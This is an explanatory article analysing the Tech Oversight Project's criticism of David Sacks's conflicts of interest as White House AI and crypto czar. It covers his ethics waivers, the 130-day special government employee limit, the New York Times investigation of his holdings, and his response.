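# The Tech Oversight Project's criticism of David Sacks's conflicts of interest as White House AI czar

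## What was David Sacks's White House job, and which ethics rules applied to it?

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, throughout. In late 2025 the Tech Oversight Project, a US advocacy group, argued that Sacks was shaping the rules for an industry in which he held hundreds of stakes, and that the push to block state AI laws served that industry. The group was accusing him of a conflict of interest, which exists when an official's government work could affect the official's own finances, even if there is no misconduct. Federal law allows the government to permit such conflicts under certain conditions, and the White House did so twice for Sacks.

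Sacks moved from South Africa to the United States as a child and became known as PayPal's chief operating officer. He then founded Yammer, a workplace messaging service that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups and managed $3.3 billion by 2023. Outside the industry he is probably best known as one of the four hosts of the podcast All-In. He also raised money for Trump's 2024 campaign, including at an event in his San Francisco home.

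### The post

Trump announced Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that the position was new and that Sacks would also lead the president's council of science advisers. The job would not require him to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. "Czar" is Washington slang for an adviser who coordinates policy on one subject; his formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The Senate did not vote on the appointment, which troubled some observers from the start, including the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest*.

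The job seems to have been part-time because Sacks wanted it that way. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, collected evidence for this in a letter of 5 May 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She cited press reports from December 2024 that the planned role had shrunk because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or take a full-time post that would need confirmation. Sacks wrote on X that he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. He later told the Washington Post, in an interview that the NZ Herald also ran, that he saw the role as "being a bit of a bridge" between the two. On crypto his role went further, since he chaired the president's working group on digital asset markets.

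### Special government employee status

Sacks served as a special government employee (SGE), a category Congress created in 1962 so that agencies could bring in experts whose main work was elsewhere. The statute defines an SGE as someone who performs temporary duties, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period.

*Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (Cusick, 2007) explains how agencies decide who is a special government employee (SGE). Cusick wrote it for ethics officials when he was director of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), the federal agency that interprets ethics rules for the executive branch. The employing agency estimates in good faith how many days a person will work over the coming year. If the estimate is 130 or fewer, the person is an SGE for the whole year, even if they end up working more. When the year ends, the agency has to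 estimate again, and the days worked in the first year bear on whether a second estimate of 130 or fewer is reasonable.

Any day with paid government work counts as a full day, however short the work. The rules are looser for unpaid work, and the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reported that Sacks drew no government salary. An unpaid adviser need not count a day on which he only does paperwork or scheduling, sends a two-sentence email about policy, or reads an article at home for 15 minutes. Any other day on which he works counts in full, including weekends and partial days. A day of numerous messages should also count, even if each message was trivial. Cusick conceded that much depends on the good faith of the agency and the adviser.

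Federal law generally bars regular government employees from taking a private salary for their government work, but it exempts SGEs completely. Craft could therefore keep paying Sacks while he advised the president.

Disclosure rules are also different for SGEs. An SGE has to file a public financial report only if the agency expects more than 60 days of work and the government salary passes a set level. An unpaid adviser therefore doesn't have to file one, however rich he is. SGEs who don't file publicly but have a real prospect of conflicts file a confidential report with their agency. Warren complained in her May letter that, because Sacks's form wasn't public, nobody outside government could check the figures the White House relied on.

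### The criminal statute

Sacks was still subject to the main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. The Code of Federal Regulations expressly applies it to special government employees. Under the law, an official may not take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that will have a direct and predictable effect on his financial interests. The interests of his spouse, his minor children and any organization he serves as a partner or employee count as his own, so Craft's holdings mattered as well as Sacks's. An official with a conflict can usually resolve it by selling the asset, stepping aside from the matter or obtaining a waiver. When Trump announced the appointment, Lai and Lowenkron expected Sacks to step aside where his holdings were at stake.

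Much depends on the meaning of "particular matter", which the regulation (Office of Government Ethics, 2001) divides into two kinds. The first involves specific parties, as in a contract, lawsuit or investigation. The second is a matter "of general applicability", which involves no specific parties but focuses on the interests of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A training handout from the Office of Government Ethics lists three questions for officials to use in identifying the second kind: how narrow the focus is, whether there is an independent reason to treat the affected people as a class, such as a shared industry or profession, and whether the matter affects them differently from everyone else.

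Broad policy aimed at a large and varied population is not a particular matter, so section 208 does not apply to it. For example, a hypothetical federal contract with one AI company would involve a specific party. A rule about what AI developers must report to the government would concern an industry, so it would be a particular matter of general applicability. A plan to teach AI skills in every public school would probably not be a particular matter of either kind, even though an investor in AI companies might eventually profit from it. A White House adviser often works near this boundary, and a single national strategy can contain items on both sides of it.

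### The crypto waiver

Section 208 allows the appointing authority to waive a conflict after finding that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's work. Under *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*, the authority may consider the type of interest, whose it is, its dollar value if known or estimable, and its value relative to the person's other assets. The authority must grant the waiver before the official acts on the matter.

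White House counsel David Warrington gave Sacks the first waiver in a memo dated 5 March 2025. The Lever quoted its central sentence, which waives conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This covers rules for the whole crypto industry but not matters that involve specific parties, so Sacks would still have been barred from working on a federal investigation of a company in his portfolio.

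According to the memo, Sacks and Craft had together sold more than $200 million in crypto-related assets, at least $85 million of it his own. NBC New York's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings* (2025) lists bitcoin, ether and solana, a crypto index fund, and shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood. Sacks had also begun to sell his interests in specialist crypto funds. He said on his podcast that he sold "because I didn't want to even have the appearance of a conflict." He gave up substantial potential gains by selling, and the same article contrasts his sales with the crypto interests that Trump kept.

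Sacks's remaining holdings were mostly stock in private companies, which is hard to sell quickly. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, identified the two main stakes. His stake in BitGo, which stores crypto for clients, made up about 2.5% of his total assets, and his stake in Lightning Labs, which builds software for bitcoin payments, made up about 1.1%. According to the memo, all such private stakes made up under 3.8% of his investment assets and were too small to be "substantial".

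The memo gives a percentage without a total. If Sacks had, for illustration, $1 billion in investments, 3.8% would be $38 million, including roughly $25 million in BitGo. If he had $300 million, the same share would be $11.4 million. For an official with $1 million in savings, it would be $38,000. The finding that the interest is insubstantial could rest on the same percentage in all three cases.

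A stake's share of a portfolio on the day of the waiver may be a poor guide to what the owner stands to gain, because a stake in a startup can multiply in value. Proportions still have some relevance, since a person with 96% of his money elsewhere has comparatively little at stake in the rest. In May, Warren asked OGE what Sacks's investments were worth in total and what advice it had given. The memo states that the White House consulted OGE, as the law requires, and that the final decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director about a month before the memo.

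Craft has since exited BitGo. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of Sacks, dates the exit to 2026. Sacks also left his White House post that year.

### The AI waiver

The second waiver covers AI and is 39 pages long, and sources disagree about its date. The Times dates both waivers to March 2025. Nextgov's *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025) dates the AI waiver to July, which is too late given that Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted the memo online on Friday 13 June. If the March date is right, about three months passed before the public could read the terms Sacks was working under.

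A waiver does not cover earlier work. Trump signed orders on crypto and AI in his first week in office, with Sacks at his side, about six weeks before the first waiver. This does not mean Sacks broke any rule. He may have taken no substantial part in drafting the orders, or they may have been broad policy to which section 208 did not apply.

According to Axios, the AI memo described sales of holdings in leading AI developers and in the giant companies that run data centers, including Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) adds Amazon. Sacks said on All-In that he had sold xAI in February or March, and that he had also given up a stake in the chip startup Groq, which later struck a licensing deal with Nvidia. Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* says he sold xAI before joining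 the administration. If Sacks meant February or March 2025, he sold it shortly after joining, since he started around 20 January.

By number, Sacks kept far more positions than he sold. The Times counted 449 remaining stakes in companies with ties to AI, many of them young firms. The White House again relied on proportion, saying that the Craft funds in which Sacks had an interest made up a low percentage of his investment assets. The memo did not disclose what the funds were worth.

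Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed a bill, the SEER Act, that would have changed most of this. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), the bill would have required the White House to get OGE's agreement before issuing a waiver, and Sacks to publish his financial disclosure and step aside from more AI and crypto matters. The proposal suggests that existing law did not require these steps.

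### Did Sacks exceed 130 days?

Warren had first written to Sacks on 6 March 2025 to ask how he had dealt with his crypto holdings (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). By May she had received no answer. On 17 September she, Stansbury and six other members of Congress wrote to ask how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They calculated that his 130th day was 29 May if he had worked every calendar day from the inauguration on 20 January, or 25 July if he had worked every business day.

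Both dates are arithmetically correct (the second leaves out five federal holidays), but they show the earliest he could have used up his days, not how often he worked. By the letter's count, 17 September was the 167th business day of the administration. To have passed the limit by then on weekdays alone, Sacks would have needed to work on more than 130 of those days, or nearly four a week.

The letter quotes responses that Craft and the White House had already given the San Francisco Standard in July. Craft said that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said that he counted only the days on which he worked as AI and crypto czar. This account is plausible on its face, since a strict half-time schedule would have brought him to about 84 days by the date of the letter.

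Working two and a half days a week would also have left him no spare days, because over 52 weeks that comes to exactly 130. One extra day every two weeks would have taken him to the limit around the middle of November. Under OGE's guidance, a day counts if he did government work, wherever he was, so a day at Craft's offices with a long call about chip exports would count. The lawmakers evidently had this in mind, since they asked whether he held meetings or answered official email while in California.

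Even if Sacks had clearly exceeded the 130-day limit, this might have had little legal effect in 2025. Warren and her colleagues cite Cusick's memo on the importance of counting days but omit its rule that the agency's initial estimate fixes an adviser's status for the year. Under that rule, Sacks would have remained an SGE on day 131 and kept his waivers and his right to outside pay. An overrun would have mattered more in January 2026, when the White House had to estimate his days again for a second year. The lawmakers asked for a list of the days he had worked by 1 October 2025, and the White House did not respond when Nextgov asked for comment. No count was public at the time of the letter, and none appears to have been published since.

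## What did the Tech Oversight Project say about Sacks?

Warren and her colleagues pursued Sacks over his waivers and working days. The Tech Oversight Project instead spent much of 2025 fighting preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law. It took up his investments only in December, after the New York Times published its investigation. Nearly all of its case about his money is in one two-paragraph newsletter item.

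### The group

The Tech Oversight Project is a nonprofit advocacy group that launched in Washington in January 2022. It has no official power to compel documents or rule on anyone's ethics. It aims to rein in "Big Tech", by which it mainly means companies like Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, and it wants stronger laws on antitrust, online safety, privacy and AI. Its *About Us* page lists its methods as "research, rapid response, and aggressive media tactics".

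PYMNTS reported in 2022 that most of the Tech Oversight Project's money at launch came from the Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes led. The founders wanted to oppose groups funded by tech companies, such as NetChoice. Sacha Haworth, the executive director, called the new group "a direct counterweight". On its website, the group now credits "everyday people" for its support and names no large donors.

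Nearly all the group's statements about Sacks quote Haworth. InfluenceWatch, whose profile of the group is plainly unsympathetic, lists her earlier jobs at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and other Democratic organizations. Her background is a reason to check the group's claims about a Trump adviser, but it doesn't affect the figures that the group took from the Times. On preemption, at least, some Republicans agreed with the group. In *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium*, written after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the group thanked the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and praised watchdogs with ties to Trump's movement.

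### Before the Times investigation

Sacks was a minor figure in this campaign for most of the year. On 30 June, the day before the Senate vote, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) condemned the moratorium as "AI amnesty" and blamed Congress and the tech companies, but did not mention Sacks.

The Tech Oversight Project seems to have first mentioned Sacks in late July, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Its newsletter *Trump 💘 Big Tech, 📈 Big Tech’s Lobbying Blitz* singled out Sacks and the White House science office for reviving the moratorium debate. It objected to a passage in the plan telling agencies to weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award funds. The newsletter criticized Sacks's influence but did not mention his investments, although the White House had posted his AI waiver online six weeks earlier. It also gave the administration some credit for its antitrust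 cases against Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta and for a law against nonconsensual intimate images.

By September the group's tone was harsher. In the Tech Oversight Project's *Google’s Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, Haworth called Trump's dinner for the heads of the largest tech companies "corruption in the Rose Garden". She was describing the companies' access to Trump, and Sacks again did not come up.

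The two releases on preemption that the group issued in November, the month of the Times investigation, do not mention Sacks either. On 19 November, in the Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025), Haworth blamed "Big Tech CEOs and their Republican allies in Congress" for trying to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. A day later the Tech Oversight Project (2025) responded to a leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws. Haworth said the draft "proves that Trump is just taking orders from Big Tech CEOs". Ten days before the Times published anything about Sacks's portfolio, the group had therefore already concluded that the industry directed the White House.

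### December 2025

After the Times investigation appeared on 30 November, the group began to name Sacks often. In early December, members of a House committee discussed a weakened version of the Kids Online Safety Act at a hearing on child online safety. Haworth said House Republicans hoped to give "their Big Tech AI benefactors, like David Sacks, a sweetheart deal" in the form of a permanent ban on state AI laws.

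"Benefactor" normally means a donor. Sacks had raised money for Trump, but Haworth cited no gift from him to House Republicans. "Big Tech" is also imprecise, because Sacks had sold his stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and much of what he kept was in young companies. Startups and large tech companies may both want to avoid fifty sets of state rules, but they are often rivals, and a startup investor could gain from the antitrust cases that the group supports.

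Haworth's remark appears in the Tech Oversight Project's *New Smoking Gun Meta Docs, the AI Super PAC Preemption Machine*, an undated newsletter that probably came out in the week of 8 December. In an item near the end, headed "Public Office, Private Payday", the group wrote that Sacks "holds 708 investments, including at least 449 in AI companies that he oversees". It also wrote that the tech executives who defended him against the Times, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, "aren't neutral observers", because they stand to profit most from his decisions. It called their endorsement "proof that Trump is ceding control of the White House" to industry executives and investors.

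The newsletter opens with a photograph of a protest against Sacks that the Tech Oversight Project did not organize. The caption credits Heat Initiative, ParentsTogether Action and parents who lost children to online harms. According to BriefGlance's *Parents vs. Preemption* (2025), the parents projected slogans onto the National Gallery of Art, near the Capitol, on the eve of the House hearing, including "Stop Sacks' AI Preemption" and "Don't Let AI Buy the Government". One of the parents, Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide, said preemption would leave families without protection "at the very moment we need protection most".

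Trump signed the order against state AI laws on 11 December. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) called it "the Trump-Sacks executive order" the next day, and Haworth said it proved that Trump's team listens only to "powerful Big Tech CEOs who fund ballrooms". (Tech companies had helped pay for Trump's new White House ballroom.) She predicted that the order would backfire because Democratic states would keep legislating while Republican states fell behind. The release links Sacks to the policy but doesn't mention his investments, which is a little surprising so soon after the newsletter.

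They are also missing from the Tech Oversight Project's last newsletter of the year, *Ending Public Funding for Big Tech AI* (2025). By then the group was writing of a "Trump-Sacks White House" and was mainly interested in Republican opposition. It quoted Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who said Sacks had "epically failed twice" to get preemption into must-pass bills. Bannon's remark is about political skill. If anything, it fits poorly with the idea that the industry was in control, since the industry had lost both times.

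### What kind of campaign was this?

The Tech Oversight Project ran a public messaging campaign against preemption, and for a few weeks it presented Sacks as the face of the policy. The headlines of its AI releases from September 2025 to June 2026 give no sign that the group filed an ethics complaint against him, called on him to resign or ran advertisements about him.

The Tech Oversight Project mostly uses statements, polls and coalition letters. Its *Our Work* lists, for example, a September 2025 poll of voters in four states on tech companies and data centers. Its *A.I* lists a national survey, released in January 2026, in which voters said by two to one that the administration was too close to Big Tech. The survey measured public opinion of the administration, not Sacks's conduct.

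Sacks then appeared less in the group's work. In March 2026, the month he left the post, the Tech Oversight Project's *Verdict Watch* attacked White House pressure on state AI laws without naming him. The group's releases that spring dealt with chatbots, the social media trials and Leading the Future, a political fund that AI executives and investors back. None of the releases' headlines mentions his departure.

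### How well does the argument hold up?

The Tech Oversight Project argues in its newsletter that the White House is handing control to the AI industry's leaders. It bases this on three claims: Sacks holds hundreds of stakes in AI companies, he oversees the AI industry, and the industry's leaders defended him when the Times raised the conflict of interest. The group did no research of its own on his finances, so its case depends on the quality of its sources and reasoning.

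The White House's own waiver confirms that Sacks kept an interest in Craft's funds, so his financial interest is well documented even without the Times. The numbers 708 and 449 come only from the Times. The Times used 449 for companies "with ties to" AI, but the group called them "AI companies", which is a narrower category. A payroll software firm that adds a chatbot has ties to AI, but few people would call it an AI company. The word "payday" also suggests money already received, while the item only describes stakes that might pay off later.

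Sacks's role in AI policy is also documented, though "oversees" overstates it. He advised the president and coordinated policy, but he could not license, inspect or fine companies as a regulator can. His role could still be worth a great deal to an investor, because one federal rule can affect hundreds of companies. The group could have said that he helped shape the rules for these companies without weakening its criticism.

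Michigan Public reported that dozens of Sacks's friends in the tech world praised him on X and attacked the newspaper. The Tech Oversight Project was right that many of them had money at stake. Andreessen's firm, for instance, is a major backer of Leading the Future. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that Sacks had no conflict of interest.

But the newsletter is wrong to treat the praise as "proof" of industry control. Praise would be strong evidence of control only if it were much less likely without it, and here it was likely either way. The executives may have liked his policies because they were profitable, or because they thought them good for the country. Some were old friends, including one billionaire who wrote that he had known Sacks "for decades". Others may have disliked the Times. A teachers' union would probably defend an education secretary who raised salaries, but that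 wouldn't show that the union ran the department.

The praise supports only a weaker claim, that Sacks's policies suited people in the industry. That could be because the industry controlled him, because he shared its views before he took the job, or because Trump wanted the same things anyway. The newsletter item includes no evidence about how decisions were made that would distinguish these explanations, such as a company's draft language appearing in an order or a policy changing soon after an executive asked for it.

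Some of the group's own reporting also counts against the idea that the White House had surrendered control. The July newsletter credited Trump's appointees with pursuing four of the largest tech companies in court. The September newsletter noted that the Federal Trade Commission announced investigations of tech companies' chatbots on the day of the White House dinner. An industry that controlled the White House would presumably have stopped both. It seems more plausible that the industry had a narrower influence, getting much of what it wanted on AI rules and less elsewhere, which would still be a serious criticism.

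The group's newsletter item puts "special government employee" in quotation marks, as if the status were suspect, but never mentions Sacks's ethics waivers, which are arguably better material for criticism. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specializes in government ethics, told Michigan Public that they were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Her view of the analysis can be disputed, but it concerns documents that anyone can read and doesn't depend on what Sacks's friends wrote about him.

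### Public Citizen and Demand Progress

Other advocacy groups criticized Sacks in the same weeks, and the consumer group Public Citizen went further than the Tech Oversight Project. In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, Public Citizen co-president Lisa Gilbert called on him to resign and asked Congress to investigate "whether he has improperly benefited himself". Radio Free (2025) republished the statement on 1 December, one day after the Times investigation.

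Public Citizen had taken up the subject earlier, in an April 2025 report, *Isn't That Special?*, which named Sacks among a dozen or so special government employees with likely disqualifying conflicts. Its author, Jon Golinger, wanted Congress to radically reform or abolish the special government employee law. This differs from the Tech Oversight Project's diagnosis, because if the law itself is too loose, the problem would remain even if Sacks had followed every rule.

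In Public Citizen's statement, Gilbert said that a tech billionaire had written the administration's AI policies, which goes beyond what is known about Sacks's role in drafting them. The release also describes his status as exempting him from "anti-corruption laws", though the main conflict-of-interest statute still applied to him outside the waivers. Still, Gilbert's request for an inquiry left open whether he had improperly profited, and an inquiry with access to his full disclosures could settle much of that question.

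Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, was closer to the Tech Oversight Project in its aims. Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) came out on 8 December, when Trump announced that he would sign the order. Despite its title, the release doesn't mention Sacks's holdings or call for him to resign. The group's policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, said that Sacks and Big Tech wanted "free rein to use our children as lab rats". Most of the statement defends state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions about jobs and health care. The group put more effort into lobbying Congress. It led a coalition of more than 250 organizations against preemption in the defense bill and generated over 61,000 petition actions.

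The Revolving Door Project kept criticizing Sacks personally after he left the White House post. In 2026 it published a review of his record that called him "a walking conflict of interest". It warned that he would still influence technology policy, because Trump had just named him co-chair of the president's science council, whose members included Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg.

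## What did the New York Times report, and how did Sacks answer?

The figures the Tech Oversight Project quoted in December 2025 came from *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a New York Times investigation published on 30 November. Five reporters worked on it for about five months and concluded that Sacks had helped make policies that benefited his friends in the industry and many of his own investments. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, responded to the reporters about most of the individual episodes.

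The headline goes further than the article. The reporters wrote that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit", and that gaps in his filings made it "difficult to determine whether his government service has netted him profits". They showed what he owned and which policies he backed, but did not identify any investment that had made him money because of those policies. Some outlets repeated only the headline's stronger claim, as in KQED's *How Trump’s AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets*.

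### What the numbers count

Sacks's full financial report is confidential, so the reporters seem to have relied mostly on the holdings listed in his two ethics waivers. They counted 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI and 20 in crypto. Roughly 240 were in neither group.

The AI waiver labels only 11 holdings as "A.I. Interests" and lists the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The reporters also counted these as AI holdings because the companies promote themselves as AI enterprises, offer AI services or have AI in their names. For example, the waiver describes the data analysis company Palantir as "software as a service", while Palantir's website advertises "A.I.-Powered Automation".

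About 98% of the AI count therefore depends on the reporters' classification. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* concedes that the 438 "aren't necessarily AI companies". But the White House's count of 11 is probably too low. Forty-one of the 438 have AI in their names, including Resemble.AI and CrewAI, and according to the waiver, many of the software companies "are likely to" use AI materially in future. A cautious count would start at about 52 and rise over time.

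The public documents do not give the value of each holding, so readers cannot tell from these numbers how much money was at stake. An ethics expert quoted by Nextgov pointed out that a small percentage of Sacks's assets could still be a "heck of a lot of money".

The count also combines stakes that Sacks held directly with stakes held through Craft. Venture capital firms invest mostly other people's money, and the partners commonly share about a fifth of the profits. If a Craft holding gained $10 million, the partners together might receive $2 million, whereas Sacks would receive the full $10 million if he owned the same stake himself.

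### Chip exports

The article gives the most space to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Sacks had not met its chief executive, Jensen Huang, before joining the administration, but three people familiar with both men told the Times that Sacks and Huang became close in the spring of 2025. Huang wanted permission to sell more chips abroad and argued that export limits would push Chinese companies to develop better chips. Sacks made a similar case inside the White House and worked to remove Biden-era limits. In July the two men made the argument to Trump in the Oval Office, and he cleared Nvidia to sell chips to China before the meeting ended.

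Hoffman replied that Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people and "wants the entire American tech stack to win". An Nvidia spokeswoman said the company's main contact on foreign sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The reporters cited analysts who thought Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from new chip sales. The article does not list Nvidia among Sacks's holdings. According to TBPN Digest's *David Sacks fires back at NYT 'hoax factory' hit piece* (2025), he disputes having direct equity in the company. The reporters argued that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the AI industry, which would help the companies he did own.

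This is possible, but exports could also hurt Sacks's startups. Many of them need computing power, which exports can make more expensive when chips are scarce. The episode is good evidence that Huang had access to the president through Sacks, but much weaker evidence that Sacks stood to gain.

### The Emirates deal

In May 2025 Sacks flew to the Middle East and struck a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would get access to the technology through the Emirates. The Times linked the $200 billion estimate to this deal, but that works out to $400,000 a chip, roughly ten times the price of a top Nvidia chip. The analysts were presumably counting several years of deliveries or including other sales.

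Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the deal, but this does not address another connection between Craft and the Emirates. Middle East Eye's *State Department watchdog asked to investigate senior Trump officials*, citing an earlier Times report, described the wealth funds of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia as early investors in Craft. Investors in a venture fund usually pay the firm fees and may put money into its next fund, so Craft had a reason to stay on good terms with both governments.

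In September 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin asked for an investigation into whether Sacks and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, had stood to gain from the chip deal. The Hill reported that they wrote to the acting inspectors general of the State and Commerce Departments and to the acting head of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE). Much of the senators' concern was about a $2 billion investment involving World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that Witkoff's son runs with Trump's sons. That connection is a stronger reason to investigate Witkoff than Sacks.

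*Sacks, Witkoff could face ethics probe over UAE deals* (Chalfant, 2025) reported on 22 December that the State Department's inspector general had replied that the office was evaluating the request. The reply, dated 12 December, did not commit to an investigation and appeared to Middle East Eye to be a standard response. The White House had said that both men followed the ethics rules. The inspector general does not appear to have announced an investigation or published any findings since.

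In February 2026, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to look into the same chip exports. By then, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the Emirates' national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. Their letter (House Oversight Democrats, 2026) discusses the financial interests of Trump and Witkoff but does not name Sacks.

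### Companies in the portfolio

The connection between policy and holdings is closest for BitGo, the crypto storage company. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law that regulates stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. BitGo works with stablecoin issuers and, after the bill passed, advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. In September, it filed to sell shares to the public. The Times calculated that Craft's 7.8% stake would be worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation.

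Hoffman said the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". This is a reasonable legal answer, because Sacks's crypto waiver allowed him to work on rules for the whole industry. It doesn't remove the financial interest, since a law that helps a whole industry can still make one investor's stake more valuable. Warren had objected months earlier, calling it an "explicit conflict of interest" for Sacks to lead a firm invested in crypto while guiding crypto policy, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*.

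The evidence on defense companies is weaker. The AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped draft, promoted autonomous drones and other military uses of AI, and he had stakes in Anduril, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero, which make drones and other military products. In September, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract for night vision goggles, but the reporters offered no evidence that the plan affected the contract. Anduril's spokeswoman said the company had worked with the Army before the plan and won the contract because of its founder's expertise. Hoffman called military AI an "obvious idea" to include in the plan.

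They also described two startups that announced funding from Craft while Sacks was in office. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* explains that Vultron, which announced $22 million in July, sells AI tools that help companies win federal contracts. Its announcement promoted Craft as the firm of a White House adviser. Vultron's chief executive said that the company mentioned Sacks because "he's a big name in A.I." and that its funding was secured before he joined the administration. Glue, a chat company that Sacks helped found, announced $20 million in October, while he still sat on its board. Hoffman said that Glue's funding was completed in 2024 and that Sacks stayed on the board because "it was allowed". If the dates are right, neither investment was a response to his appointment, though Vultron still got some publicity from his title.

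### The AI summit and the All-In podcast

Sacks originally wanted his podcast, All-In, to run the July 2025 forum at which Trump presented the AI Action Plan. All-In asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events, according to a proposal that the Times saw. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worried that the forum would look like an official endorsement of the podcast, and two people with knowledge of the event said she insisted on a second host. Sacks then brought in the Hill and Valley Forum, which runs an annual conference for technology and government officials. Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the event, and the organizers would not disclose how much either paid.

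Hoffman said that All-In lost money on the event and that "no V.I.P. reception occurred". Neither statement contradicts the sponsorship proposal, because an organizer can try to sell access and still lose money. The objection is also significant because it came from Trump's chief of staff, who had no obvious reason to embarrass Sacks.

The podcast may have profited from his job. Its hosts interviewed four cabinet secretaries and filmed a private tour of the Oval Office. The reporters estimated that ticket sales for its annual conference rose from $15 million to about $21 million in 2025. They based this on public attendance estimates and a ticket price of $7,500. At that price, $21 million equals about 2,800 full-price tickets.

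Sacks gave up podcast revenue related to AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but Hoffman confirmed that he could still share in sales of tickets and of All-In's $1,200 tequila. These sales are probably the most direct way his job could have earned him money, since they do not depend on a startup becoming more valuable. It's hard to tell how much of the podcast's growth was due to his job, because it was already popular.

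### What did he sell, and when?

The White House told the Times that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might pose a conflict. That figure and the count of 449 remaining AI investments could both be right, because the percentage may measure value rather than the number of investments. Suppose an investor had $99.5 million in Meta and Amazon and $500,000 spread over 400 startups. If he sold his Meta and Amazon shares, he would dispose of 99.5% of the value but keep 400 of his 402 investments. The White House's figure also depends on which holdings it thought might pose a conflict, and it includes sales that Sacks had only begun.

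The waivers do not include the dates when Sacks sold his stakes in Meta, Amazon and other companies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he had sold the conflicting interests or received a waiver. Sacks's lawyers said he sold within the time his ethics agreements allowed. Without dates and prices, nobody outside government can check either statement or work out whether he gained or lost by selling when he did.

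### Sacks's general defense

Sacks responded on X the day the article appeared. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025), he wrote that whenever he disproved one accusation, the Times "pivoted to the next allegation". He called the article a "nothing burger" made of "anecdotes that don't support the headline". He has a point about the headline, since the reporters could not establish whether he had profited.

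Sacks published a four-page letter to the Times with the post. It came from Clare Locke, a law firm that specializes in defamation. The lawyers accused the paper of setting out "to sully Mr. Sacks' reputation" and called some of its suggestions about his influence on government purchasing "completely made up". They also argued that the reporters misunderstood the role of a special government employee. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* reports that they accused the Times of playing down similar conflicts among Democrats, naming the former Biden adviser Anita Dunn and the former State Department official Huma Abedin. If true, this is a fair complaint about the newspaper, but it doesn't show that Sacks had no conflict.

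Gizmodo noted that Clare Locke wrote the letter before publication, in response to the reporters' questions. Some of it therefore addresses claims that are not in the article. For example, the lawyers objected to a suggestion that Sacks had lacked an AI ethics letter for a time, but the published article dates both waivers to March. The reporters had also asked about a dinner with Huang that never happened, and they dropped the claim from the article.

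Sacks saw these changes as proof of bad faith, but they could just as well be ordinary fact-checking. Reporters are supposed to put claims to their subject and drop the ones that turn out to be wrong. A long series of failed accusations might suggest that the reporters started with their conclusion, but judging that would require seeing all of their questions.

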